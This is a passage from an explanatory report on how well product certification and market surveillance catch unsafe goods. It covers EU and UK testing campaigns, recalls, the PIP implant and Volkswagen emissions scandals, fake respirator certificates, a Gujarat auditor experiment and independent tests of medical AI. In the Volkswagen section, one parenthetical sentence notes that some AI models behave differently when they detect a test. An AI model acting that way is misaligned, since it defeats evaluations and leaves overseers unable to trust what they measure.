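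Other campaigns show the same pattern. In one from 2022, 8 of 94 toys failed the chemical tests, but 35 had some fault when markings were also counted, according to the European Commission's factsheet *Chemicals in toys*. Austria's food and product safety agency, AGES, examined 62 paper and cardboard toys and objected to 15, according to its *Safety of toy books and puzzles and other paper/cardboard toys* (2022). All 15 had a missing or inadequate declaration of conformity, and the only other fault was one missing CE mark.

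Faults in markings sometimes matter for safety. Fifteen of the CASP lighting chains lacked a proper name and address for the maker or importer, which makes a recall harder but does not cause electric shocks. Another 15 had a missing or faulty warning about electric shock from broken lamps. Seven heaters lacked the warning to keep small children away. A count of "formal" faults combines all three kinds of fault.

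A failed test also does not always mean that a product is dangerous. The European Commission concluded that the stroller failures in its 2022 campaign pointed mainly to quality problems, with 10 strollers rated a serious risk and 22 a low one. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 gas barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed, 23 for missing documents or markings and 31 on performance. Yet authorities had rated only one appliance a serious risk and four a high risk, against 37 rated low, with a few assessments still open.

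### The British sampling programme

Britain's figures look worse still. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, pays for local officials to send suspect products to laboratories run by local authorities. Between April 2024 and March 2025, seven laboratories tested 583 products and found 464 (80%) non-compliant, according to OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* (2026). Cosmetics had the highest rate, with 168 of 183 non-compliant, compared with 117 of 138 toys and 114 of 170 electrical goods.

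This total also includes different kinds of fault. OPSS counts 359 failures on physical safety, a category that includes areas such as mechanical strength, chemicals and electrical safety but excludes labelling. Because one product can have several of these failures, at most 359 products failed on physical safety. At least 105 of the 464 therefore failed only on something else, such as labelling.

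The share of non-compliant products has stayed between 76% and 86% in every year since 2020. OPSS advises officials to pick out products that are likely to break the rules, so the steady share may only mean that they were equally good at this each year. It doesn't show that about four in five products in British shops are non-compliant, and OPSS warns readers not to estimate national compliance from the results.

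### How suspicion inflates the failure rate

The Commission similarly warns that CASP results "do not offer a statistically robust representation" of the European market. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be.

Suppose a country's shops sell 1,000 models of high chair, and 100 of them would fail a test. Inspectors suspect 150 models on the basis of complaints, prices and past cases, and 60 of those would fail. If the inspectors test 50 of the suspected models, they will find about 20 failures and can truthfully report a failure rate of 40%. The rate is 10% for the whole market and under 5% among the 850 models that nobody suspected.

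Nobody could work out the market's 10% failure rate from the 40% found in targeted tests. Suppose a second country had the same 150 suspect models, but 255 of the other 850 would also fail. Its market failure rate would be 31.5%, yet its inspectors would still find about 20 failures in 50 tests of suspect models. Inspectors in either country could learn which market they were in only if they also tested some of the chairs they had no reason to suspect.

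In CASP, authorities first choose the types of product they are worried about and then choose the individual items. The 2024 round included slime toys because so many had failed in 2019. Authorities also pre-selected the 431 samples in an earlier round, covered in the European Commission's *CASP2022 Final Report*.

*Large scale EU customs control action* (European Commission, 2026) describes an operation in which customs officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods arriving from outside the EU and found that more than half broke EU rules. Laboratories then tested a selection and found 84% of it dangerous. The announcement does not explain how the items were chosen. If officers sent the ones that already looked worst, the 84% figure is very weak evidence about the rest of the 20,000, and weaker still about the billions of parcels that nobody opened.

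Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In 2019, 39 of 195 slime toys (20%) failed for boron, and in 2024, 46 of 180 (26%) did. The increase may be due to worse slime or to inspectors getting better at spotting the bad ones. The Commission also reports that dry and powdery slimes improved while sticky ones got worse, but in 2024 authorities sorted the toys using a newly published specification, so some may have changed category.

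### Online sweeps that check only the listing

Authorities can check far more products if they don't buy them. In the EU's 2026 "product safety sweep", they examined nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* (2026) dates the checks to between May and July. Only 58% of the listings identified the product, gave the maker's details and named a responsible person in the EU. The other 42% lacked at least one of these (The Brussels Times, *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short*, 2026). Authorities sent marketplaces 560 orders about faulty listings.

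The 42% measures how often information was missing. It can't be compared with the 40% of high chairs that failed laboratory tests, because no one in the sweep tested whether chairs tip over.

A sweep doesn't even establish that the information in a listing is true. The European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep*, on the 2025 exercise, calls the work "pro-forma checks". Some authorities looked further and found fully completed listings that named responsible persons who didn't exist, or real businesses that didn't know a seller had named them.

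A sweep can show whether anyone could trace the seller if a product turned out to be dangerous, and whether marketplaces are meeting their legal obligations. By 2026, 91% of the marketplaces had registered with the EU's alert system, up from 53% a year earlier. The listings may have improved too. In 2026, 58% were complete in all three respects, while in 2025 the share can have been no higher than 52%, because only 52% gave full details of the maker. But the sweeps covered different products and marketplaces, and in 2025 the largest platforms did much better than the small ones (65% against 24% on the maker's details), so a change in the mix could explain the whole gain.

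Sweeps also find products that someone else has already tested. In 2025 authorities found 16 listings for products already under an EU danger alert. Finding such listings is probably a sweep's most direct contribution to safety, and it depends entirely on an earlier product test.

Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre checked 50 listings for children's furniture and found fault with 36. In the same year, it separately tested 130 products bought from platforms outside the EU and found 56% unsafe. It did not match the listings to the tested products, so these figures can't establish whether products with faulty listings are more likely to be unsafe.

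### From a failed test to a recall

In February 2025, the Irish consumer authority announced the recall of a baby soother whose shield had broken in an impact test, leaving a piece small enough to choke on (CCPC, 2025). About 10,200 of the soothers were in Ireland. Testing a few samples led to action on thousands of products in homes, which is a large part of the case for laboratory testing. However, many failed tests don't lead to a recall.

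When a product fails, the authority first assesses the risk by considering what injury the fault could cause and how likely that injury is. If a product contains a banned chemical or exceeds a legal limit for one, the risk counts as serious without further assessment. Of the 287 CASP products in the Commission's total, authorities rated 102 a serious risk, 19 high, 18 medium and 56 low. The other 92, nearly a third, had none of these ratings.

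The authority can then have the product withdrawn from shops and warehouses, or recalled, which also involves asking buyers to return it. Lesser measures include stopping sales and telling the maker to improve the product or add a warning. The authority can also alert other countries through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products.

| CASP 2024 products | Rated serious risk | Recalls | Safety Gate alerts |
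|---|---|---|---|
| Soothers and soother holders | 32 | 21 | 20 |
| High chairs | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| Lighting chains | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Small electric heaters | 7 | 2 | None reported |
| Disposable e-cigarettes | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bicycles | 18 | 14 | 7 |
| Slime toys | 23 (serious or high) | 17 | 24 |

Seven heaters were a serious risk, but none of the campaign's 68 alerts was for a heater, since the other six product groups account for all of them. Authorities reported only 33 measures of any kind for the 50 non-compliant heaters, so at least 17 heaters had no recorded measure. The same was true of at least 11 e-cigarettes. These figures stop at 26 May 2025, and some cases were probably still open. Newer work shows the delay too. When the European Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026) came out, authorities had rated six seats a serious risk and recalled two,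 and were still deciding what to do about nine models.

British records are less complete. OPSS requires local authorities to enter every non-compliant result and their response in a national database, but it could match only 213 of the 464 failures to an entry. Of those 213, 198 had at least one corrective action, most often a seizure of goods, and there were 21 recalls. This means 43% of the failures have a documented response. Officials may have acted on many of the other 251 without recording it, or recorded it in a way that OPSS couldn't match, so the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 97%.

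The database has gaps even for the cases that reach it. According to OPSS's *Product Safety Database report 2025 to 2026* (2026), 1,074 of the 2,396 notifications (45%) in the year to March 2026 had no risk level, which officials don't have to supply when they submit a case. Products were reported only as non-compliant, not as unsafe, in 980 notifications, some of which may also have lacked a risk level. Of the 3,368 products notified, 62% had a corrective action on record. Some of the rest were still under investigation or had turned out to be safe.

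Even an alert doesn't reliably end a product's sale. National authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025. That same year, an automated search of more than 1.6 million websites found over 20,800 offers of products already listed there (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). In ten cases during the 2025 sweep, authorities found a product or listing back online after a marketplace had taken it down.

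## Certificates that were wrong: case histories and a field experiment

Laboratory campaigns count bad products but rarely explain how a bad product got good papers. Finding out takes an investigation, and long investigations mostly follow scandals. A French maker of breast implants held a valid certificate while using a different silicone from the one in its file. Diesel cars passed the official emissions test but polluted far more on the road. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, traders sold respirators with forged certificates or certificates from companies with no authority to issue them.

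### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, got the CE mark for its silicone gel implants in 2000 through the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, according to the British Department of Health's *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) Breast Implants*. From 2003 breast implants were in the highest risk class for medical devices, which put them among the products checked most closely before sale. The notified body had to review the design file as well as the maker's quality system.

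The design file described a gel from the supplier NuSil, but most of the implants made since 2001 held a different gel, according to the French regulator Afssaps in *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010). The company's batch records also named the approved gel, so an auditor who compared the two would presumably have found that they agreed.

A chemical analysis would have exposed the fraud. When the regulator had implants from the factory analysed, chemists confirmed that the gel was not the declared one and was not good enough for implants. A strength test might have missed the fraud. Afssaps' *PIP Silicone Gel Pre-Filled Implants* (2011) reports that the implants met the standard for stretching and fatigue, and failed only on tearing. The gel also irritated the tissue of rabbits. Quality varied so much between batches that a result for one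 implant was not a reliable indication of the next. In 2011 the regulator concluded that the gel did not damage DNA, but a year later it decided that the batches differed too much for any overall conclusion.

Nobody outside the company found out for nine years. The main warning was a rise in reported ruptures, which Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) sets out year by year:

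| Year | Ruptures reported by surgeons and hospitals | Ruptures reported by PIP itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 | 84 |
| 2008 | 21 | 120 |
| 2009 | 29 | 124 |

The regulator relied on the surgeons' figures because it wanted to compare makers on the same basis, and only two of the other seven had sent in their own reports. It attributed PIP's larger numbers to over-reporting. By the surgeons' count, about 0.11% of the PIP implants sold had ruptured by the end of 2009, slightly less than the 0.12% for one competitor. With PIP's own reports added, PIP's rate was 0.61%. Although PIP was deceiving its certifier, its reports to the regulator were the best evidence that something was wrong.

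Surgeons had been reporting far too few ruptures. The regulator later went through patient records at one hospital and found that 25 of 1,023 PIP implants (2.4%) had ruptured.

One surgeon in Marseille did persist. In July 2008 he reported an implant that had ruptured after eight months, and in November he emailed the regulator about the quality of implants from two manufacturers. He sent a formal letter in October 2009 and got a reply in March 2010. Meanwhile, in November 2009, one of the regulator's outside experts had passed on a tip-off with photographs of containers at PIP that held raw material that did not come from NuSil.

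Two inspectors arrived on 16 March 2010 for an announced visit, the regulator's first inspection of the company since June 2001. One of them later told the court that they had come to investigate the ruptures and did not suspect fraud, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. That is hard to reconcile with the photographs, unless nobody had shown them to the inspectors. On the second day an inspector came across suspicious drums by chance, according to an earlier article in the same newspaper. The regulator stopped sales on 29 March.

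By then, about 30,000 women in France and more than 42,000 in Britain had PIP implants. According to Mediapart, an internal report at the regulator estimated that acting as soon as the evidence justified it would have spared 6,000 to 10,000 French women.

### What the certifier had to check

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, never looked at the company's business records and never had an implant checked. These facts come from *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued the notified body for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

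If she was right, a documentary check could have caught the fraud by covering invoices rather than the technical file. A maker writes its technical file for the certifier, but it keeps invoices to pay its suppliers, and falsifying those convincingly means involving other people.

The case for the certifier was that neither its contract nor the law required any of this. A German appeal court had agreed, holding that the contract was a private matter between TÜV Rheinland and PIP, that certification served to meet the conditions for selling the product and not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. The court added that bringing patients into the contract would extend the certifier's liability without limit. Several parties argued before the EU Court that unannounced visits, product tests and requests for further data were optional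 under the directive, and that notified bodies should have wide discretion over them.

The EU Court accepted part of this. It ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, check devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The Court also held that the purpose of the notified body's work was to protect the people who end up with the device, rejecting the idea that certification was not there for patients. Whether they could claim damages was a matter for national law. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), a note from a set of London barristers, describes the ruling as "some comfort" for notified bodies.

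Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The certifiers' reply was largely correct about the directive, which said that a notified body "may" make unannounced visits and "may" run tests. The reply is a much weaker defence of the certificate itself, because a duty that begins only when evidence appears does little good if the certifier never looks where the evidence would be. The authorities were not well placed to notice such evidence either, because the directive did not require notified bodies to send them audit reports routinely.

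The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test a sample of devices or of the production process against the technical documentation. This duty took effect eleven years after the discovery of the drums, although the UK government reported that member states had begun a voluntary programme of improvements in the meantime.

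### Diesel cars that passed the official test

The approval file for a Volkswagen diesel contained real measurements. Technicians ran the car on laboratory rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measured its exhaust, which met the limits. An honest outside laboratory that repeated the test would have got much the same result, so product testing gave no protection as long as it used the test in the rulebook.

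In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work, hoping to show Europeans how clean diesels could be under stricter American rules. The results, published in May 2014, showed that two Volkswagens that had passed when tested on rollers exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, on the road. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit, so a diesel car could evidently meet it on the road.

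For more than a year, Volkswagen told Californian and federal regulators that its diesels' high emissions on the road had a technical cause, and it recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. In September 2015, with approval of its next year's diesels at stake, it admitted that the software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only then. (Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, even without being programmed to.) The deception lasted about six years, starting with the 2009 American models. By Volkswagen's own count, some 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

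Europe had less excuse for being surprised, because in 2011 the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements in which diesel cars emitted, on average, two to four times the limit. The limit applied to the laboratory test, so exceeding it on the road was not in itself illegal. After the scandal, the British government tested 37 diesel models and found that the newest generation averaged about six times the laboratory limit on the road. It found no sign that other makers had used software like Volkswagen's. Much of the gap therefore arose without such software, because engineers had designed cars to pass a particular test that was not much like ordinary driving.

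Two changes in EU law followed. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a road test, which at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020, each member state has had to check at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Few other products have a legal minimum number of checks after sale.

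### Respirators with worthless certificates

In March 2020 hospitals were buying respirators from any company that had them. In the EU a notified body must certify respirators before sale, and many consignments came with a document that looked like such a certificate. The European Safety Federation, a trade association for protective equipment, began collecting suspicious examples that month. Some were forgeries. Others came from real certification companies that were not authorised to certify protective equipment, and had issued a "voluntary" certificate or a confirmation that they had received some papers.

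A careful desk check could catch most of these without laboratory tests. The Commission keeps a public list of notified bodies that shows what each one may certify, so an inspector can look up the number on the certificate and ask the body whether it issued the certificate. The same check would not have helped in the PIP case, because the body would have truthfully confirmed that the certificate was genuine.

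Buyers short of time either relied on the certificate or tested the product. The Dutch health ministry received 1.3 million masks from a Chinese maker on 21 March 2020, all covered by a quality certificate. It had handed out about half of them when tests showed that they did not fit closely or filter properly. It recalled them within about a week.

The largest set of test results comes from the United States, where the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approves respirators. At the request of states, employers and hospitals, it tested foreign models that it had not approved but that the FDA had allowed for the emergency. A respirator of this kind should stop at least 95% of fine test particles. AHA (2020), the American Hospital Association, gives the results of 105 assessments, which covered 102 models from 87 makers:

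| Result | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| Every unit filtered at least 95% | 33% |
| Some units did and some did not | 27% |
| Every unit fell below 95% | 40% |

The mixed results show that small samples can mislead. In more than a quarter of the assessments, a buyer who tested a single mask could have seen it either pass or fail.

On 7 May 2020, partly because of these tests, the FDA removed 57 respirators from its emergency list. It had opened the list to many Chinese makers only five weeks earlier, in some cases based on test reports the makers submitted. This was much faster than the nine years for PIP and six for Volkswagen, probably mainly because a filtration test is cheap, takes minutes and gives a number.

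These figures do not measure how often a certificate was false. NIOSH's *NPPTL Respirator Assessments to Support the COVID-19 Response* explains that the samples came without certificates of approval and that NIOSH could not vouch for their authenticity. Some of the failures may have been counterfeits of a good maker's product. People may also have been more likely to send in masks they distrusted.

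In a later American project, NIOSH bought filters and cartridges online that sellers falsely described as NIOSH-approved, and tested them to its own standard. *Fraudulent Respirator Components Fail NIOSH Tests* (2025), published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports that 20 of 240 particle filters passed (8%), and none of the 132 cartridges meant to stop chemical vapours. A false approval claim was therefore a strong predictor of a bad product, stronger than any fault in a declaration of conformity in the European campaigns. The project also shows that such products were still being sold years after the emergency.

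Forging a certificate was already illegal, so there was little to add to the law on that point. In 2024 the EU added emergency rules for future shortages to its law on protective equipment. Under these rules, notified bodies give priority to crisis goods, and a national authority can allow products onto the market before they have finished the usual assessment if it is satisfied that they are safe.

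### A field experiment on who pays the auditor

Scandals cannot show how often certificates are wrong, because they involve only faults that were discovered. Nobody has counted the sound certificates or the wrong ones that remain unnoticed. To get a rate, someone has to repeat the certifier's measurements on a reasonably typical set of cases.

The case histories also raise the suspicion that certifiers may be lenient in order to keep customers. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, as the law provides, and a certifier that finds too many faults may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. But a certifier caught being lenient can lose its authorisation and its reputation. Which risk matters more is an empirical question that the case histories cannot settle.

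Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the reliability of third-party audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not measuring.

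The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. For the treatment plants, four things changed:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
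- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the better half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same visits to some of the control plants, so that both groups had audits and backchecks to compare.

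For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of control plants were over the limit, while backchecks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking too good.

Over all the pollutants, the results work out as follows.

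| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, by backcheck | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, by auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference: false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditors caught at most 35% of the violations under the old system and at most 86% under the new one. These upper bounds assume that every reading they reported as over the limit really was.

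The 29% is an imperfect estimate for the control plants as a whole, because the researchers gave priority to control plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, and roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. But giving priority to those plants also let the researchers compare the same audit firms under both systems. The firms reported more honestly at treatment plants than at control plants, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms.

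Treatment plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were many times over the limit. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but often did so for a huge one. A few extreme readings at control plants enlarge the 0.21 estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

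### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks, because every treatment plant received all three. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a generous fixed fee could simply keep the money if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire.

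The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomize the bonus and have to assume that nothing else changed at the turn of the year.

The Gujarat result therefore does not prove that having someone else pay certifiers is enough to make them honest, because the experiment tested several changes together and the repeat measurements may have been the most important.

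### From pollution auditors to product certifiers

The researchers think the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever the audited company hires the auditor, and they knew of no market that works otherwise. They limit their claim about the size of the effect to the setting they studied.

There are good reasons to be careful about applying the Gujarat findings to notified bodies. The Gujarat auditors were small firms that sold reports for less than the work would have cost, while a large notified body has a reputation to protect and is supervised by a public authority. The researchers accept that reputation can count for more in concentrated markets, but they point to the recent financial history of the United States as a sign that it is not enough. The work also differs, because a pollution auditor reports a number that someone else can soon measure again, while a notified body mostly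 judges whether a design file and a quality system are adequate, and two honest assessors may disagree about that.

Auditors in Gujarat reported compliance that they had not found, whereas TÜV Rheinland, according to the EU Court, made its visits but did not look at the silicone. An assessor picked at random and paid from a central fund might well have missed it too if given the same list of things to inspect. But a certifier that did not depend on PIP for its fee might have used more of the optional powers that the directive gave it, though nobody can tell from one case.

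The idea seems workable outside an experiment. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors. European product law has no such requirement, even for medical devices that run on AI.

Since PIP, Europe has added surprise audits with a sample test, which the notified body does itself. A backcheck like those in Gujarat would test the certifier. An authority would take certified products at random, have them measured and compare the results across notified bodies. The experiment doesn't show whether either kind of check does much good while the maker still picks and pays the certifier, because no plant in it had the checks alone.

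## Medical AI: approved products tested by outsiders

The closest thing to a Gujarat-style backcheck on certified AI takes place in hospitals. Researchers take a program already on sale, run it on stored scans of patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed, and count its mistakes.

Medicine is better suited to outside testing than most fields. Approval covers a stated use, such as finding lung nodules on adults' chest X-rays, which gives testers a specific claim to check. Public lists show which products are on the market. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and Dutch researchers keep a register of CE-marked ones. Hospitals also keep old scans and records of which patients turned out to be ill. Employers have no comparable records, because nobody finds out how well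 rejected applicants would have done the job.

In external validation, outsiders test a program on new data. The two basic results are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program does not flag. Sensitivity corresponds to the detection rate of a paper check, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Most programs give each scan a score and flag everything above a cut-off, so a lower cut-off finds more cancers but also flags more healthy people. To compare programs regardless of their cut-offs, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

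A lighting chain tested in the laboratory campaigns either passes or fails, but EU law sets no minimum sensitivity for a program that reads chest X-rays. Outside tests of medical AI therefore produce a range of results rather than a count of failures, so nobody can calculate what share of failing products the paper check detects.

### Published evidence for CE-marked products

EU law requires the maker of a medical AI product to have clinical evidence, but the evidence isn't public. Hospitals that want to know how well a product works mostly have to rely on journals.

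In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked radiology products and found none as of 2020 for 64 of them. A follow-up by the same Dutch group, also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covers products listed in March 2023.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
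| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with a peer-reviewed study | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a study of the effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Studies independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Studies with data from several hospitals | 30% | 41% |
| Studies that followed new patients instead of using old scans | 19% | 16% |

(In the last three rows, the 2023 column covers only studies added since the first survey.)

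Some of the improvement comes from products having been on sale for longer. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a study rose from 39% to 81%. But about half of the 88 new products also had one, a higher share than across the whole market in 2020.

The types of study have changed less. In May 2026 the group published *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 16 CE-marked products. Hall (2026) reported in *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* that only 6.7% of the studies behind these products followed new patients, and none measured whether patients did better.

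A product without a published study may still work well. Its maker may have run a sound test and put it in the technical documentation, which a notified body can read but the public can't. Some products also need less evidence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that a study of accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, and that larger trials might only raise the price. Nor does a published study mean that a product is good, since the surveys counted papers regardless of their results, and the vendor was involved in more than half of the newer ones.

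The amount of outside checking behind a CE mark varied by product. In the first survey, 32 of the 100 products were in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. Another 53 were in classes that required assessment by a notified body, and the researchers couldn't determine the class of the other 15. Products that did much the same job, such as spotting blocked arteries in the brain, were sometimes in different classes. The Medical Device Regulation was expected to move most of this software into the higher classes. The number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, which Antonissen and colleagues attribute partly to the stricter rules and partly to investors losing interest.

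### Several products on the same images

Products tested in separate studies are hard to compare, because one study's patients may have larger and more obvious tumours than another's. A head-to-head test avoids this problem by running every product on the same images.

The Dutch initiative Project AIR independently tested nine approved products from eight companies. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) tested how well seven of them detected lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 386 patients from Dutch hospitals. A chest radiologist had used CT scans to establish which patients had nodules. Seventeen human readers, from trainees to experienced radiologists, read 140 of the same X-rays and reached an average AUC of 0.81. Four products did better, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, and the researchers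 found no clear difference between the other three and the readers.

The remaining two products estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Their typical errors were 0.63 and 0.57 years, against 0.68 years for human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are good results for certified AI, but the makers chose whether to take part, and eight of the 17 eligible products went untested. If makers with doubts about their products were more likely to stay away, the results overstate how well products on the market perform. The project has kept the main set of test images confidential, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*, so that makers can't train on them and the researchers can reuse them.

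A newer and larger comparison, published in May 2026, found much wider differences. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield ran seven products on the chest X-rays of 5,235 people, taken for any reason at one British centre in 2020 and 2021. Only 1.4% had a confirmed cancer visible on the X-ray. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. Those percentages fit 72 visible cancers, of which the least sensitive product found 15 and the most sensitive 56. Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, so the products each wrongly flagged from about 80 to more than 2,100 people.

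Of the people one product flagged, 1.5% had a visible cancer, compared with the 1.4% expected from picking people at random. Like the paper check in the invented example of 100 lighting chains, the product's flag gave a doctor almost no information.

Some of the spread probably comes from where each company set its cut-off. A company may reasonably decide that a busy hospital wants few false alarms, and accept that its product will miss more. The AUCs, which don't depend on the cut-off, ranged less widely, from 0.80 to 0.94. But the choice of cut-off can't explain a product that flags people almost at random, and the products also disagreed about which people to flag. Their agreement score was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The X-ray of one 86-year-old woman showed a classic sign of cancer. Three products found nothing on it, and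 another marked the right place but labelled it as a collapsed section of lung.

All seven products have the CE mark, as Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) notes, and one also has FDA clearance. The mark therefore did not distinguish the product that found 56 cancers from the one that found 15. This doesn't mean the weakest product broke the law. The results come from a single centre, so the ranking might differ at another hospital. Two Dutch radiologists who had worked on Project AIR wrote in an editorial that researchers now need to find out why the tools differ, as well as by how much.

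A product can perform well on average and still do poorly on some types of case. Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that three commercial programs for finding broken bones did moderately to very well on simple fractures but had limited accuracy with multiple fractures and dislocations.

### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

The United States publishes more about what happens after approval. Nearly all AI devices there reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test the product on new patients. If this lets weak products through, some of them should later be recalled.

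*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had recalls in the FDA's database as of November 2024. There were 182 recalls in all, because one device can have several problems and one problem can affect several devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

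Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls; about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although the researchers had taken them from its own agency's public database.

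Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers allowed for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. A stock exchange listing was an even stronger predictor: devices from listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors may press companies to launch too early. It is also possible that large companies find more faults because they have more devices in use and better systems for collecting complaints.

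The second explanation shows why an association with recalls doesn't prove a cause. A recall happens only if a product has a fault, somebody notices it and the company acts on it. A bad program that nobody monitors will have no recalls. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and companies may fix many AI faults this way.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found another likely reason for the association. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them.

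| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

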